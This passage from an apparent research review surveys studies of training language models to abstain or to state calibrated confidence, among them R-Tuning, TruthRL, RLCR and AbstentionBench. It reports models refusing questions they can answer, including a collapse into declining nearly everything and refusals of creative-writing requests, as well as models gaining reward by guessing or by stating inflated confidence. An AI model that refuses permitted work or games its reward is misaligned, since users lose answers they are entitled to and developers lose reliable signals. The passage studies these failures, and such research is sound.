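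The results on other datasets are less impressive than they look. Cheng and colleagues measure a "truthful rate", the share of questions a model either answers correctly or correctly declines. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the tuned model scored 69.9%, compared with 61.5% for the prompt alone. But 75.4% of these questions counted as unknown, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher than any version the researchers trained. On questions about invented entities, the prompt alone made the model decline 91.7% of the time, which left little room for tuning to improve the result.

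Yang and colleagues measured needless abstention on several datasets, so their results are better evidence about transfer. In the next table, "unknown" is the percentage declined among questions that the model did not answer correctly either before or after tuning. "Needless" is the percentage declined among questions that the original model answered correctly. The last two columns use 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model can't have read, and 1,000 easy questions that it almost certainly knows.

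| Method | Trivia: unknown | Trivia: needless | Google searches: unknown | Google searches: needless | 2023 papers: unknown | Easy questions: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33.8 | 12.5 | 19.8 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 1.5 |
| Threshold of 0.1 | 47.7 | 9.9 | 31.0 | 9.8 | 34.2 | 8.0 |
| Threshold of 0.1, with verbal confidence | 58.9 | 10.7 | 51.1 | 13.6 | 79.9 | 3.6 |
| All ten attempts | 67.7 | 15.9 | 64.7 | 24.4 | 86.2 | 9.4 |

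Every tuned model declined more unknown questions than the prompted one, including on datasets it hadn't trained on. Outside trivia, every tuned model also declined more questions that the original model could answer. Training on all ten attempts led to the highest rates of declining both kinds of question. Part of the reason is probably that this training sets a stricter standard for answering. After it, a model that gives its most likely reply should decline roughly when more than half its attempts were wrong, rather than nine tenths.

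The verbal confidence method is more informative because it uses the same threshold as the simplest method. On the 2023 papers, it raised the share of questions declined from 34% to 80%, while needless abstention on the easy questions fell from 8.0% to 3.6%. Information about how reliable its answers were seems to have helped the model choose which questions to decline, rather than just making it decline more.

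Yang and colleagues conclude that their models respond to whether they know the answer, not to a shortcut learned from TriviaQA. The transfer does make such a shortcut unlikely, but the models could still have learned to say "I don't know" to obscure questions, which would also separate questions about recent scientific papers from easy ones.

R-Tuning gave more mixed results. Zhang and colleagues used ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They trained on half the subjects in each dataset and tested on the other half. Their measure, average precision, is high when a model's most confident answers are correct.

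| Test questions | LLaMA 7B, R-Tuning | LLaMA 7B, ordinary tuning | LLaMA 13B, R-Tuning | LLaMA 13B, ordinary tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained subjects | 93.6 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 74.6 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 64.1 |
| MMLU, trained subjects | 59.1 | 58.2 | 68.9 | 51.9 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 68.7 | 66.4 | 77.4 | 67.4 |

With a third, smaller model included, R-Tuning beat ordinary tuning in four of the six comparisons on new subjects. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so these gains may not all come from better confidence. Zhang and colleagues call the ability to decline a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task. They also report better scores on an unseen dataset after training on five datasets together, but their table supports this only for the larger model.

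The R-Tuning paper also tested its method on questions with false premises or made-up concepts. After R-Tuning, LLaMA 7B declined 95% to 99% of them, compared with 18% to 35% after ordinary tuning. None of these questions should get an answer, so here too a model that declined everything would score 100%.

### Whose knowledge the labels describe

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the labels had to match the model by tuning Llama on labels made from the answers of two other assistants, Mistral 7B Instruct and Baichuan2 7B Chat. The truthful rate on trivia fell from 74.8% with Llama's own labels to 69.0% with Mistral's and 61.9% with Baichuan's. They concluded that a model needs labels based on its own knowledge.

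The other assistants' datasets also contained more "I don't know" replies, though, and Llama learned to decline more of everything.

| Source of labels | Declined, of questions Llama didn't know | Declined, of questions Llama knew |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 84% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 92% | 61% |
| Baichuan2 7B Chat | 97% | 81% |

A rough calculation can separate how often Llama declines to answer from how well it chooses which questions to decline. Suppose the tuned model scores each question for unfamiliarity and declines if the score is above a cutoff, and that the scores of known and unknown questions follow two bell curves of equal width. The percentages in the table then imply that the centres of the curves are 1.18 standard deviations apart with Llama's own labels, 1.13 with Mistral's and 0.95 with Baichuan's. Under these assumptions, Llama learned to tell its known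 and unknown questions apart almost as well from Mistral's labels as from its own, and most of the damage came from declining too readily. A fair comparison would need the same share of refusals in each dataset.

Labels based on one model's wrong answers may also mostly mark questions that are hard for any model. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the questions their own models had got right and the ones they had got wrong. In 13 of 15 combinations of dataset and model, GPT-3.5's answers varied more on the questions that the smaller model had got wrong. The researchers describe those questions as intrinsically more difficult.

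They also made labels without an answer key, by sampling ten answers to each question and marking the half of the questions with the most varied answers as "unsure". These labels worked better than labels based on correctness in all six comparisons on ParaRel, but worse in four of six on MMLU. A model trained this way learns to report how consistent its answers are. Consistent answers can be wrong, but reporting consistency may be closer to a sense of its own state than reporting correctness would be.

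### How many graded examples are enough

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained models to state their confidence in an answer, rather than to decline to answer, and measured how much training this needed. They trained the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B on about 20,000 answers, each graded right or wrong, from 16 datasets.

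Tuning on about 1,000 graded answers beat the simpler methods and worked almost as well as tuning on 20,000. Prompting alone did much worse when the models had to write their own answers to MMLU questions without seeing the options. Better models weren't better calibrated, and even the best prompted model separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the weakest tuned model. Kadavath's group had got good results from prompting, but with twenty worked examples in the prompt, whereas these prompts for confidence had none.

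A thousand examples is tiny compared with pretraining, so the tuning very likely built on something the models already had. But it did more than read out a finished estimate. Kapoor and colleagues trained a probe on the last layer while leaving the model unchanged, and it worked well enough only on multiple-choice questions. For open-ended questions, they had to change the model's internal processing with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights. A probe on earlier layers might have done better, but the last-layer probe did no better than a classifier that used general-purpose sentence embeddings instead of the model's activations.

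To test what the tuned models had learned, the researchers replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones and kept the original grades, so that a model could learn only which questions tend to produce errors. A model trained on this data did surprisingly well, about as well as the probe, but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. The confidence estimates therefore partly reflect how hard the question is and partly an assessment of the answer.

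The estimates also transferred to the social sciences, which the training data barely covered. But Mistral 7B predicted Llama 2 7B's mistakes better than Llama did, and Kapoor and colleagues conclude that what the models learn is probably not specific to the model being judged. This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it might seem, because the models could read the proposed answer, which gave a better-informed judge an advantage whether or not Llama had some sense of its own limits. Still, although the experiment meets the requirements of few examples and transfer, it gives no sign that self-knowledge helps a model predict its own mistakes.

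### Unfamiliar examples and the default reply

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of what models learn from this kind of training. When a tuning example asks for something the base model knows, the model can lower its loss by retrieving the answer. When the example is unfamiliar, the model has nothing to retrieve, but it can still learn which replies tend to go with unfamiliar questions. The best it can do without using the content of the question is

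P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

where sᵢ is the reply or reward attached to example i and L is the loss. In supervised tuning, P_unf is just how often each reply occurs among the unfamiliar examples. Suppose half of them have the answer B and half have C. Guessing B or C with equal probability costs 0.69 per example, while spreading the guess over four letters costs 1.39. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would learn this blind guess and fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

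They tested the prediction by tuning Llama 2 7B on versions of MMLU that differed only in the unfamiliar examples. In one version, the correct answers to those examples were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. Both tuned models usually chose the right letter on familiar questions. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's answers shifted towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's shifted towards B and C.

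The TriviaQA experiment measured how unfamiliar each question was by sampling twelve answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones, then tuned the model on three versions of the data. When every question had its true answer, the tuned model gave more false answers as questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar questions had "I don't know" instead, the model said "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar. The third version had just as many "I don't know" replies but assigned them without regard to familiarity, and that model declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate. After reinforcement learning, models similarly guessed or abstained on unfamiliar questions depending on which earned more reward.

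The elicitation account explains one part of these results well. All the questions in an experiment had the same format, so the prompt's wording can't have determined when the tuned model declined. That depended on something about the question that correlated with the base model's failure rate.

The rival account explains the other part, that the model responds to unfamiliar questions with whatever training attached to them. The model learned to say "I don't know" in the same way it learned to prefer B and C, which no one would take as an admission of ignorance. The two accounts disagree mainly about whether the model detects that it lacks an answer or only that a name is rare or a topic is hard. Kang and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

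### Keeping training answers within what the model knows

These early experiments used short questions and models from 2023. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues extended the idea to long replies from a real instruction-tuning dataset in *Stick to What You Know* (August 2026). They split each reply into separate claims and had another model write five questions about every factual claim. The base model, Qwen 3 4B, answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of its questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. The researchers then removed unknown claims from the replies, and replaced a reply with a refusal if too little of it was left.

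In the paper's most informative experiment, the training sets all had the same prompts, with 302 refusals and 1,777 other replies. They differed only in the share of factual claims in those other replies that were known. The tuned models were then asked for 500 biographies and for descriptions of 500 varied things, such as places and companies.

| Known claims in training | Biographies declined | Supported claims in the other biographies | Descriptions declined |
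|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 97 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 45 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 22 |

After training on the same 302 refusals, the model declined to write 214 biographies or only 4, depending on the rest of the training data. Kang and colleagues' explanation predicts this. If the other replies contain many claims the model doesn't know, it learns that the usual response to unfamiliar material is to keep making claims. However, the replies also got shorter as the share of known claims fell, from an average of 16.5 claims to 12.6, and the experiment used only one base model.

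The full method roughly halved the number of supported claims in the biographies compared with ordinary tuning, from 5,061 to 2,561, because the model declined to write about 252 people instead of 4. Becker and colleagues found that nearly all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinarily tuned model had made things up, which suggests that the refusals were fairly well targeted.

The model was worse at choosing when to decline on UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable questions and unanswerable ones containing false premises or invented concepts. On one part, made by replacing nouns in real search queries with invented ones, it declined 79% of unanswerable questions, up from 51% with ordinary tuning. The published precision and recall imply that it also declined 47% of answerable questions, up from 24%. That rate roughly doubled on the other two parts as well. Overall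 accuracy rose by 2.6 and 3.8 points on two parts and fell by 1.8 on the third, so the model mainly declined more often and became only slightly better at choosing when to do so.

It also declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them requests for creative writing. A missing fact can't explain a refusal to write a story, so the model had learned a habit of refusing that went beyond gaps in its knowledge.

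### Tracing abstention to training examples

Ordinary instruction data contain some refusals already, so researchers would like to know which examples a model's abstentions come from. In September 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, scored individual examples with influence functions. These estimate how a behaviour f would change if training gave slightly more weight to an example z:

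influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇f is the change in the model's weights that would increase the behaviour fastest, ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the example, and H describes how the overall training loss curves around the current weights. The researchers measured the behaviour, f, as the average log-probability of abstaining replies to 300 questions. An example with a positive score is predicted to encourage abstention.

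The scores poorly predicted what happened when the researchers retrained four open models. Doubling the weight of high-scoring examples, or deleting low-scoring ones, had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the replies worked much better. The researchers took 2.5% of the training data from either end of the ranking, kept the instructions and replaced the replies with abstentions. The models then abstained more, and they abstained less when the new replies encouraged answering. Both effects were larger than when the researchers replaced the replies in randomly chosen examples.

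In one of the examples scored as discouraging abstention, the instruction asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?", and the original reply compares them confidently. Changing a reply like this has a large effect because the instruction already raises the possibility of not knowing, and training on the reply teaches the model how to respond to it. As in Kang and colleagues' experiments, training can teach a model either to answer the same kind of question or to say it doesn't know.

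The work offers less evidence about whether a model recognises gaps in its own knowledge. Luo and colleagues tested questions that nobody can answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world, and questions with false premises. A model could decline these by drawing on pretraining text about the limits of human knowledge. The rewritten examples also had much less effect on questions that were subjective or lacked context, partly because the researchers chose the examples for their influence on the other two kinds.

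### A token with no earlier meaning

All of these methods except Kapoor and colleagues' teach the model when to use English phrases that pretraining has already tied to human ignorance. *I Don't Know* (2024) avoids this by adding a new token, IDK, to the model's vocabulary. It gives the token a random starting vector, so the token has no earlier meaning, and then continues pretraining on ordinary text with an objective that moves some of the probability to IDK where the model is uncertain about the next token. A model that would have wrongly completed a sentence with "Germany" can then produce IDK instead.

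The training signal comes from the model's own uncertainty in predicting text, so nobody has to grade answers, set a threshold or write refusals. The method clearly teaches something new, since the token meant nothing before training, but it also depends on information the model already has, as the elicitation account requires. The paper reports that the model also used the token when answering questions, a task the training data weren't designed for.

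But a model can also be uncertain about the next token when it knows a fact and could word it in several ways. If training moves probability to IDK in those cases too, a developer who used the token to make the model abstain would lose correct answers.

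## What preference feedback and reward design do to calibration and abstention

How reinforcement learning affects abstention depends on how the reward for a wrong answer compares with the reward for "I don't know". In RLHF, labellers' preferences determine this comparison. Since 2025, several groups have instead set an explicit reward for abstaining, or rewarded models for stating accurate confidence levels. The results for RLHF don't carry over to these newer methods.

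### Calibration before and after RLHF

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report of 2023. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam before and after post-training, and compared the probability it assigned to each answer letter with how often that letter was right. The expected calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. Because the comparison covers post-training as a whole, it doesn't show which stage made calibration worse. The Mistral 7B results from Nakkiran and colleagues suggest it was preference training rather than instruction tuning.

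GPT-4 may still have tracked which answers were right, even though its error was ten times larger. Kadavath and colleagues had found in 2022 that a similar distortion in Anthropic's RLHF model was easy to repair. Temperature scaling with a divisor of 2.5 removed most of the miscalibration.

For a question with two options, dividing the logits by 2.5 turns a confidence of 0.98 into 0.83 and a confidence of 0.80 into 0.64. The model is still more confident in the first answer. The correction uses the same number for every question, so it can't add information about which answers are right. If answers at 0.83 are then right about 83% of the time and answers at 0.64 about 64% of the time, the model must already have been separating better answers from worse ones, and RLHF had exaggerated its confidence without erasing those differences.

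The repair supports this conclusion only if the corrected confidences still vary, because a model that gives every answer the same confidence can also be well calibrated. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones very well, so it meets this condition.

### Confidence in words

In 2023, Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state their confidence in their answers to trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA. The stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, often with about half the calibration error. The models therefore still had some usable information about their accuracy, although RLHF had distorted the probabilities that would normally reflect it. The better calibration could also come partly from imitation, since a model trained on many statements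 like "about 80% sure" may learn to avoid extreme numbers.

Leng and colleagues found that reward models can encourage overconfidence. They attached high or low confidence scores to the same responses and had reward models rate them. The reward models tended to give higher ratings to responses with high confidence scores, whether or not the responses were good. A language model trained with such a reward model can get higher rewards by stating more confidence, even if its answers don't improve. Calibration improved when they trained the reward model on examples with explicit confidence scores, or adjusted the reward according to the stated confidence.

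Ordinary RLHF thus seems to teach a manner of speaking, as the rival account holds, but a confident one rather than a cautious one. The model's underlying signal of what it knows can survive this training, which is compatible with the elicitation account. Even so, RLHF as practised often works against elicitation by weakening the link between what a model can get right and how sure it sounds.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

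Developers increasingly train models on questions with checkable answers, which avoids the biases of a reward model. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This discourages abstention, because any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues illustrated the point in 2025 by comparing two models with the same knowledge. One answers "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, while the other always guesses. The second will score higher on any benchmark that counts only correct answers, because some guesses are right and wrong answers lose no points. They argue that hallucination persists because developers compare and select models by such benchmarks. Since the argument is about scoring, it applies even to a model with perfect knowledge of its own limits, and a model that guesses under this grading may still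 be able to recognize what it doesn't know.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how this reward affects stated confidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B to reason before answering questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different articles. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. But when they asked the trained model for its confidence, its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). The calibration error was 0.37, equal to the model's error rate, as it would be if the model claimed to be 100% sure of every answer.

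The probabilities of the same model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, so they still contained information about which answers were right, although the model's stated confidence did not. After training on mathematics, the answer probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.52. Damani and colleagues note that a reasoning model usually reaches its answer before writing the final line, so that line has a high probability whether or not the answer is right. A separate classifier given the mathematical reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.78, so errors were still detectable from the text.

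### One training step with a reward for abstaining

The simplest way to stop rewarding guesses is to give a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Most of the recent studies combine this reward with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples several replies to one question and computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

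Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table gives worked examples for groups of eight replies.

| Correct / wrong / abstaining | Mean reward | Advantage of correct | Advantage of wrong | Advantage of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 1 / 2 | 0.50 | +0.71 | −2.12 | −0.71 |
| 2 / 3 / 3 | −0.13 | +1.44 | −1.12 | +0.16 |
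| 0 / 7 / 1 | −0.88 | no such reply | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 3 / 5 / 0 | −0.25 | +1.29 | −0.77 | no such reply |
| 0 / 8 / 0 | −1.00 | no such reply | 0 | no such reply |

Abstaining has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which matches the threshold of 0.5 implied by a penalty of 1. In the last two groups no reply abstains, so training can't reinforce abstention. In the last group training has no effect, because every reply has the same reward and therefore zero advantage. This is the cold-start problem Goldberg described, and it arises on the very questions where learning to abstain matters most.

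If the reward treated abstentions and errors alike, the group with seven wrong answers and one abstention would also provide no training signal, since all eight replies would score −1. In the first two groups, abstentions would have the same negative advantage as errors.

Each step uses the sampled answers to estimate whether the model knows the answer in the behavioural sense. But the reward doesn't depend on why the model abstained, so it can also reinforce a habit of declining questions that look obscure.

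### More abstention or better abstention

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used this reward to train the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. For comparison, they built a version of R-Tuning by sampling 256 answers to each training question and training the model to reply "I don't know" if none was correct.

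The table gives averages over the four sets when the models answered from memory. "Declined" is what remains after subtracting correct and wrong answers, and the last column is the number of correct answers divided by all answers given.

| Model and training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Correct among answers given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompt only | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 38 |
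| Llama, R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 37 |
| Llama, abstentions scored as errors | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 37 |
| Llama, TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 60 |
| Qwen, prompt only | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 27 |
| Qwen, R-Tuning | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 | 46 |
| Qwen, abstentions scored as errors | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | 29 |
| Qwen, TruthRL | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 59 |

R-Tuning and TruthRL made Llama decline about equally often, but Llama gave many more correct answers and fewer wrong ones after TruthRL than after R-Tuning. Declining at random would reduce correct and wrong answers in proportion, so TruthRL did more than raise the rate of abstention. After R-Tuning, 37% of the answers Llama gave were correct, the same share as if it had declined at random. But ordinary supervised tuning on the same questions cut Llama's accuracy to 24.8%, so R-Tuning may have made Llama better at choosing what to decline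 while making its answers worse.

Wei and colleagues conclude that TruthRL teaches models to recognise the limits of their knowledge. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the TruthRL model, given retrieved documents, declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong. But a model that declined every question would have scored perfectly on that set. On questions that ask which of two things is larger or earlier, also with retrieved documents, correct answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. Most of that improvement came from better answers, so it has little to do with recognising limits.

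Some of the ability to abstain was present before this training. When Wei and colleagues sampled several replies from Llama before this training and took the most common one, it was wrong less often and abstained more often as they added samples. Training that rewarded only correct answers mostly removed this benefit. TruthRL can therefore be seen as preserving and strengthening a tendency that other training would have suppressed. However, Llama had already been trained as an assistant, so its developer may have taught it that tendency.

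### Separating better answers from better choices

In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, worked out how much of such a gain comes from abstaining on the right questions. They compare a trained model with its untrained starting model, which answers everything and leaves a separate confidence measure to withhold the least confident answers. They set the cutoff so that both answer the same share of questions, c. The error rate among the answers given is then

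error rate = e/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D

Here e is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. A is the net number of wrong answers the method corrects, divided by the number of questions it answers. D is the share of withheld questions the starting model would have got wrong.

Suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 20 questions, including 15 it previously got wrong, and corrects 5 other errors without adding new ones. It then makes 20 errors in 80 answers, an error rate of 25%. In the formula, 0.4/0.8 is 0.50, and subtracting 0.0625 for the corrected answers and 0.1875 for the errors avoided by declining gives 0.25.

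The researchers applied this to TruthRL with three models and three question sets. On average, the starting model would have wrongly answered 84.29% of the questions that TruthRL declined. The figure was 59.47% for a simple filter based on the starting model's token probabilities, and 84.64% for one based on semantic entropy, which involves sampling several answers and measuring how much they differ in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage over the semantic entropy filter came from giving better answers.

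This partly supports the elicitation account. Disagreement among the starting model's sampled answers already indicated its errors as well as TruthRL's abstentions did, and TruthRL learned to decline about equally well without sampling several answers. We would expect this if training connected an existing signal to the model's replies. However, the results don't show that TruthRL uses the same signal, because two methods can have the same success rate while declining different questions. The starting models were also already tuned as assistants, so the signal may not come from pretraining.

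In this comparison, supervised tuning with R-Tuning led to worse abstention than filtering the starting models' answers by semantic entropy. R-Tuned models had an average error rate of 29.0%, while their starting models had 23.6% when the filter withheld the same share of answers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained models only to be accurate and filtered their answers afterwards with a probe. This gave an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower on average than three versions of TruthRL. The error rate was about 5 points lower on Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, but TruthRL did slightly better on the other two models.

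Accuracy training often weakened the confidence signals in the models' own output, especially in Llama, but a probe refitted to the trained model's activations worked about as well as before. This matches the evidence from RLHF. Training that doesn't reward honest confidence can distort what a model's output reveals about its errors while leaving much of that information readable inside the model.

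### Changing the reward for abstaining

If a model compared its chance of being right with the rewards, it would abstain more as the reward for abstaining rose, starting with its least reliable answers. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues tested this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (January 2026), using medical exam questions with an added "I don't know" option. They kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1. The table gives their results for Qwen3 4B, which got 67.5% right before training when it had to answer every question.

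| Reward for abstaining | Best to answer if p exceeds | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Correct among answers given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 | 61 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 | 64 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 | 67 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 | 82 |

In the first three rows, the answers Qwen gave were no more reliable than its answers to the whole exam before training. Only the last row shows Qwen getting better at choosing which questions to answer. If the untrained model had declined 41% of questions at random, it would have answered about 40% of all questions correctly and 19% wrongly, whereas the trained model answered 48% correctly and 10% wrongly. The test set had only about 100 questions, though, so the last figure in that row could easily be off by 10 points.

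A smaller model, Granite 3.3 2B, responded much more sharply. It declined 7% of questions when the reward for abstaining was −0.25, 78% at 0 and all at 0.3. At a reward of 0, it was right on about 70% of the questions it still answered, so some of those were probably worth answering even at 0.3. Declining everything suggests that Granite learned to abstain because abstaining usually earned more reward, without weighing the rewards against its chance of being right on each question.

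By contrast, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that changing the abstention reward usually had little effect. They trained separate TruthRL models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which should raise the probability of being right above which a model does best to answer from 0.25 to 0.75. In eight of nine settings, the share of questions the models answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. So the reward can affect abstention drastically or hardly at all, and neither pattern looks like a model deciding whether to answer based on its probability of being right.

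Jha and colleagues also tried to train Granite on open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, it said "I don't know" only about 0.03% of the time. After reinforcement learning, its accuracy improved but it never said "I don't know". To get around this, they first tuned Granite on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". Random labels can teach a model to use the phrase but not when to use it, so this is a fairly clean test of Schulman's idea that a model should learn the phrase through imitation and when to use it through reinforcement learning.

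After both stages, Granite got 35% of the problems right, got 26% wrong and declined 39%. Of the answers it gave, 57% were correct, up from 46% before training. But it was still less accurate on the questions it chose to answer than the model trained with reinforcement learning alone, which answered every problem and got 66% right. When the supervised stage used questions Granite had actually got wrong, the result was even worse, with only 39% of its answers correct. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the much larger share of "I don't know" replies after that stage, about 60%.

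### Declining what the model still knows

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why some models end up declining to answer nearly everything. If the training questions are hard enough that answering all of them would lose points, the quickest way to improve the score early in training is to abstain more on every question, because the model uses many of the same weights for easy and hard ones. The model could then earn points by answering the easy questions, which should train it to answer them again, but by that stage the training signal may be very weak.

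The size of each update contains the factor a(1 − a), where a is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but about 0.00002 at a = 0.00002, some 12,000 times smaller. Che and colleagues show that the usual form of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which should prevent such extremes, contains the same factor, so its effect on the update shrinks along with the reward's.

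They then produced this collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B, using trivia questions and forcing the first token of each reply to signal either an answer or a refusal. On 500 questions the model could answer reliably, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. Yet when forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

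This is the clearest case in which abstention doesn't reflect missing knowledge. The average reward rises throughout training, because declining everything scores 0 and answering everything scores less than 0. A developer who looked only at the reward, or at the falling number of errors, would think the training was working. They would have to measure forced-answer accuracy to see that the model is refusing questions it can answer.

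The experiment exaggerates the risk somewhat, since Che and colleagues chose the mix of questions to make answering everything a losing policy. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed, but after about 6,000 steps it began answering most of the easy questions again. Che and colleagues add that TruthRL may have avoided the problem because its model could consult documents, which made the training questions easier.

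They found another problem in GRPO. Once a model almost always abstains, a group of eight responses will contain at most one answer. If that answer is wrong, its advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 3, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. If it is correct, its advantage is +2.65. GRPO then reinforces answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds one half, even if the developer set a penalty of 4.5, which implies a threshold of 0.82.

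### Rewarding accurate confidence

Che and colleagues recommend that the model always answer during training and report its confidence, leaving the developer to withhold unreliable answers later. Damani and colleagues had already trained a model in this way. Their reward is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and q is the confidence the model states. If its chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². For the bridge's opening year, with p = 0.6, an honest 60% earns 0.36 on average. Claiming certainty earns 0.20 and claiming a confidence of zero earns nothing.

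The first term is necessary because the squared penalty alone would reward deliberately wrong answers. An honest answer about the bridge would lose 0.24 on average, while an obviously false year given with zero confidence would lose nothing. The combined reward removes this incentive. Che and colleagues point out that it still does little to reward improvement on questions where p is near zero, since p² is almost flat there, so they give correctness twice the weight.

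The next table compares this method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), to training with the ordinary reward for correct answers. The researchers trained models both ways on HotpotQA and also tested them on six other question sets.

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: calibration error | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
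| Base model, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, answer probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR improved discrimination as well as calibration. On HotpotQA, the model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as answer probabilities did after ordinary training, so RLCR may have taught the model to state information it already had. On the other datasets, stated confidence did better than both the answer probabilities and the classifier, with no loss of accuracy. A more cautious tone alone would be a difficult way to explain that result.

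It is less certain what the model learned to detect. Damani and colleagues had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA prompts, and a model can detect a missing paragraph by reading the prompt, without any sense of what it remembers. The prompt also told the model to analyse its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence as a number. But leaving out this analysis increased the calibration error on the other datasets only from 0.21 to 0.26, so most of the benefit didn't depend on it.

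The trained model's confidences were also inconsistent. If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences for different answers should add up to no more than 1. On unfamiliar kinds of questions they often added up to more, although the ordinarily trained model did worse. A single well-formed estimate of what the model knows wouldn't produce this inconsistency.

Che and colleagues' own version reads the confidence from the model's activations. With this version, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had collapsed under the abstention reward improved. The share of questions on which its confidence was high enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

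### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Much of the training of today's reasoning models rewards correct answers, so by the grading argument they should abstain less. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a careful respondent wouldn't simply answer, including ones with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Training models to reason worsened abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science, which such training focuses on. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

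Most of these questions test whether a model detects a defect in the question, which is different from detecting a gap in its own knowledge. A model may also detect the defect and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

A reward can restore this kind of abstention. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained Qwen2.5 3B on problems, about 30% of which lacked the information needed to solve them. On those problems, the model earned 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. The share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, while the share of answerable questions it declined rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. When trained without unanswerable problems,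 it declined 4.4% of unanswerable questions and 0.5% of answerable ones.

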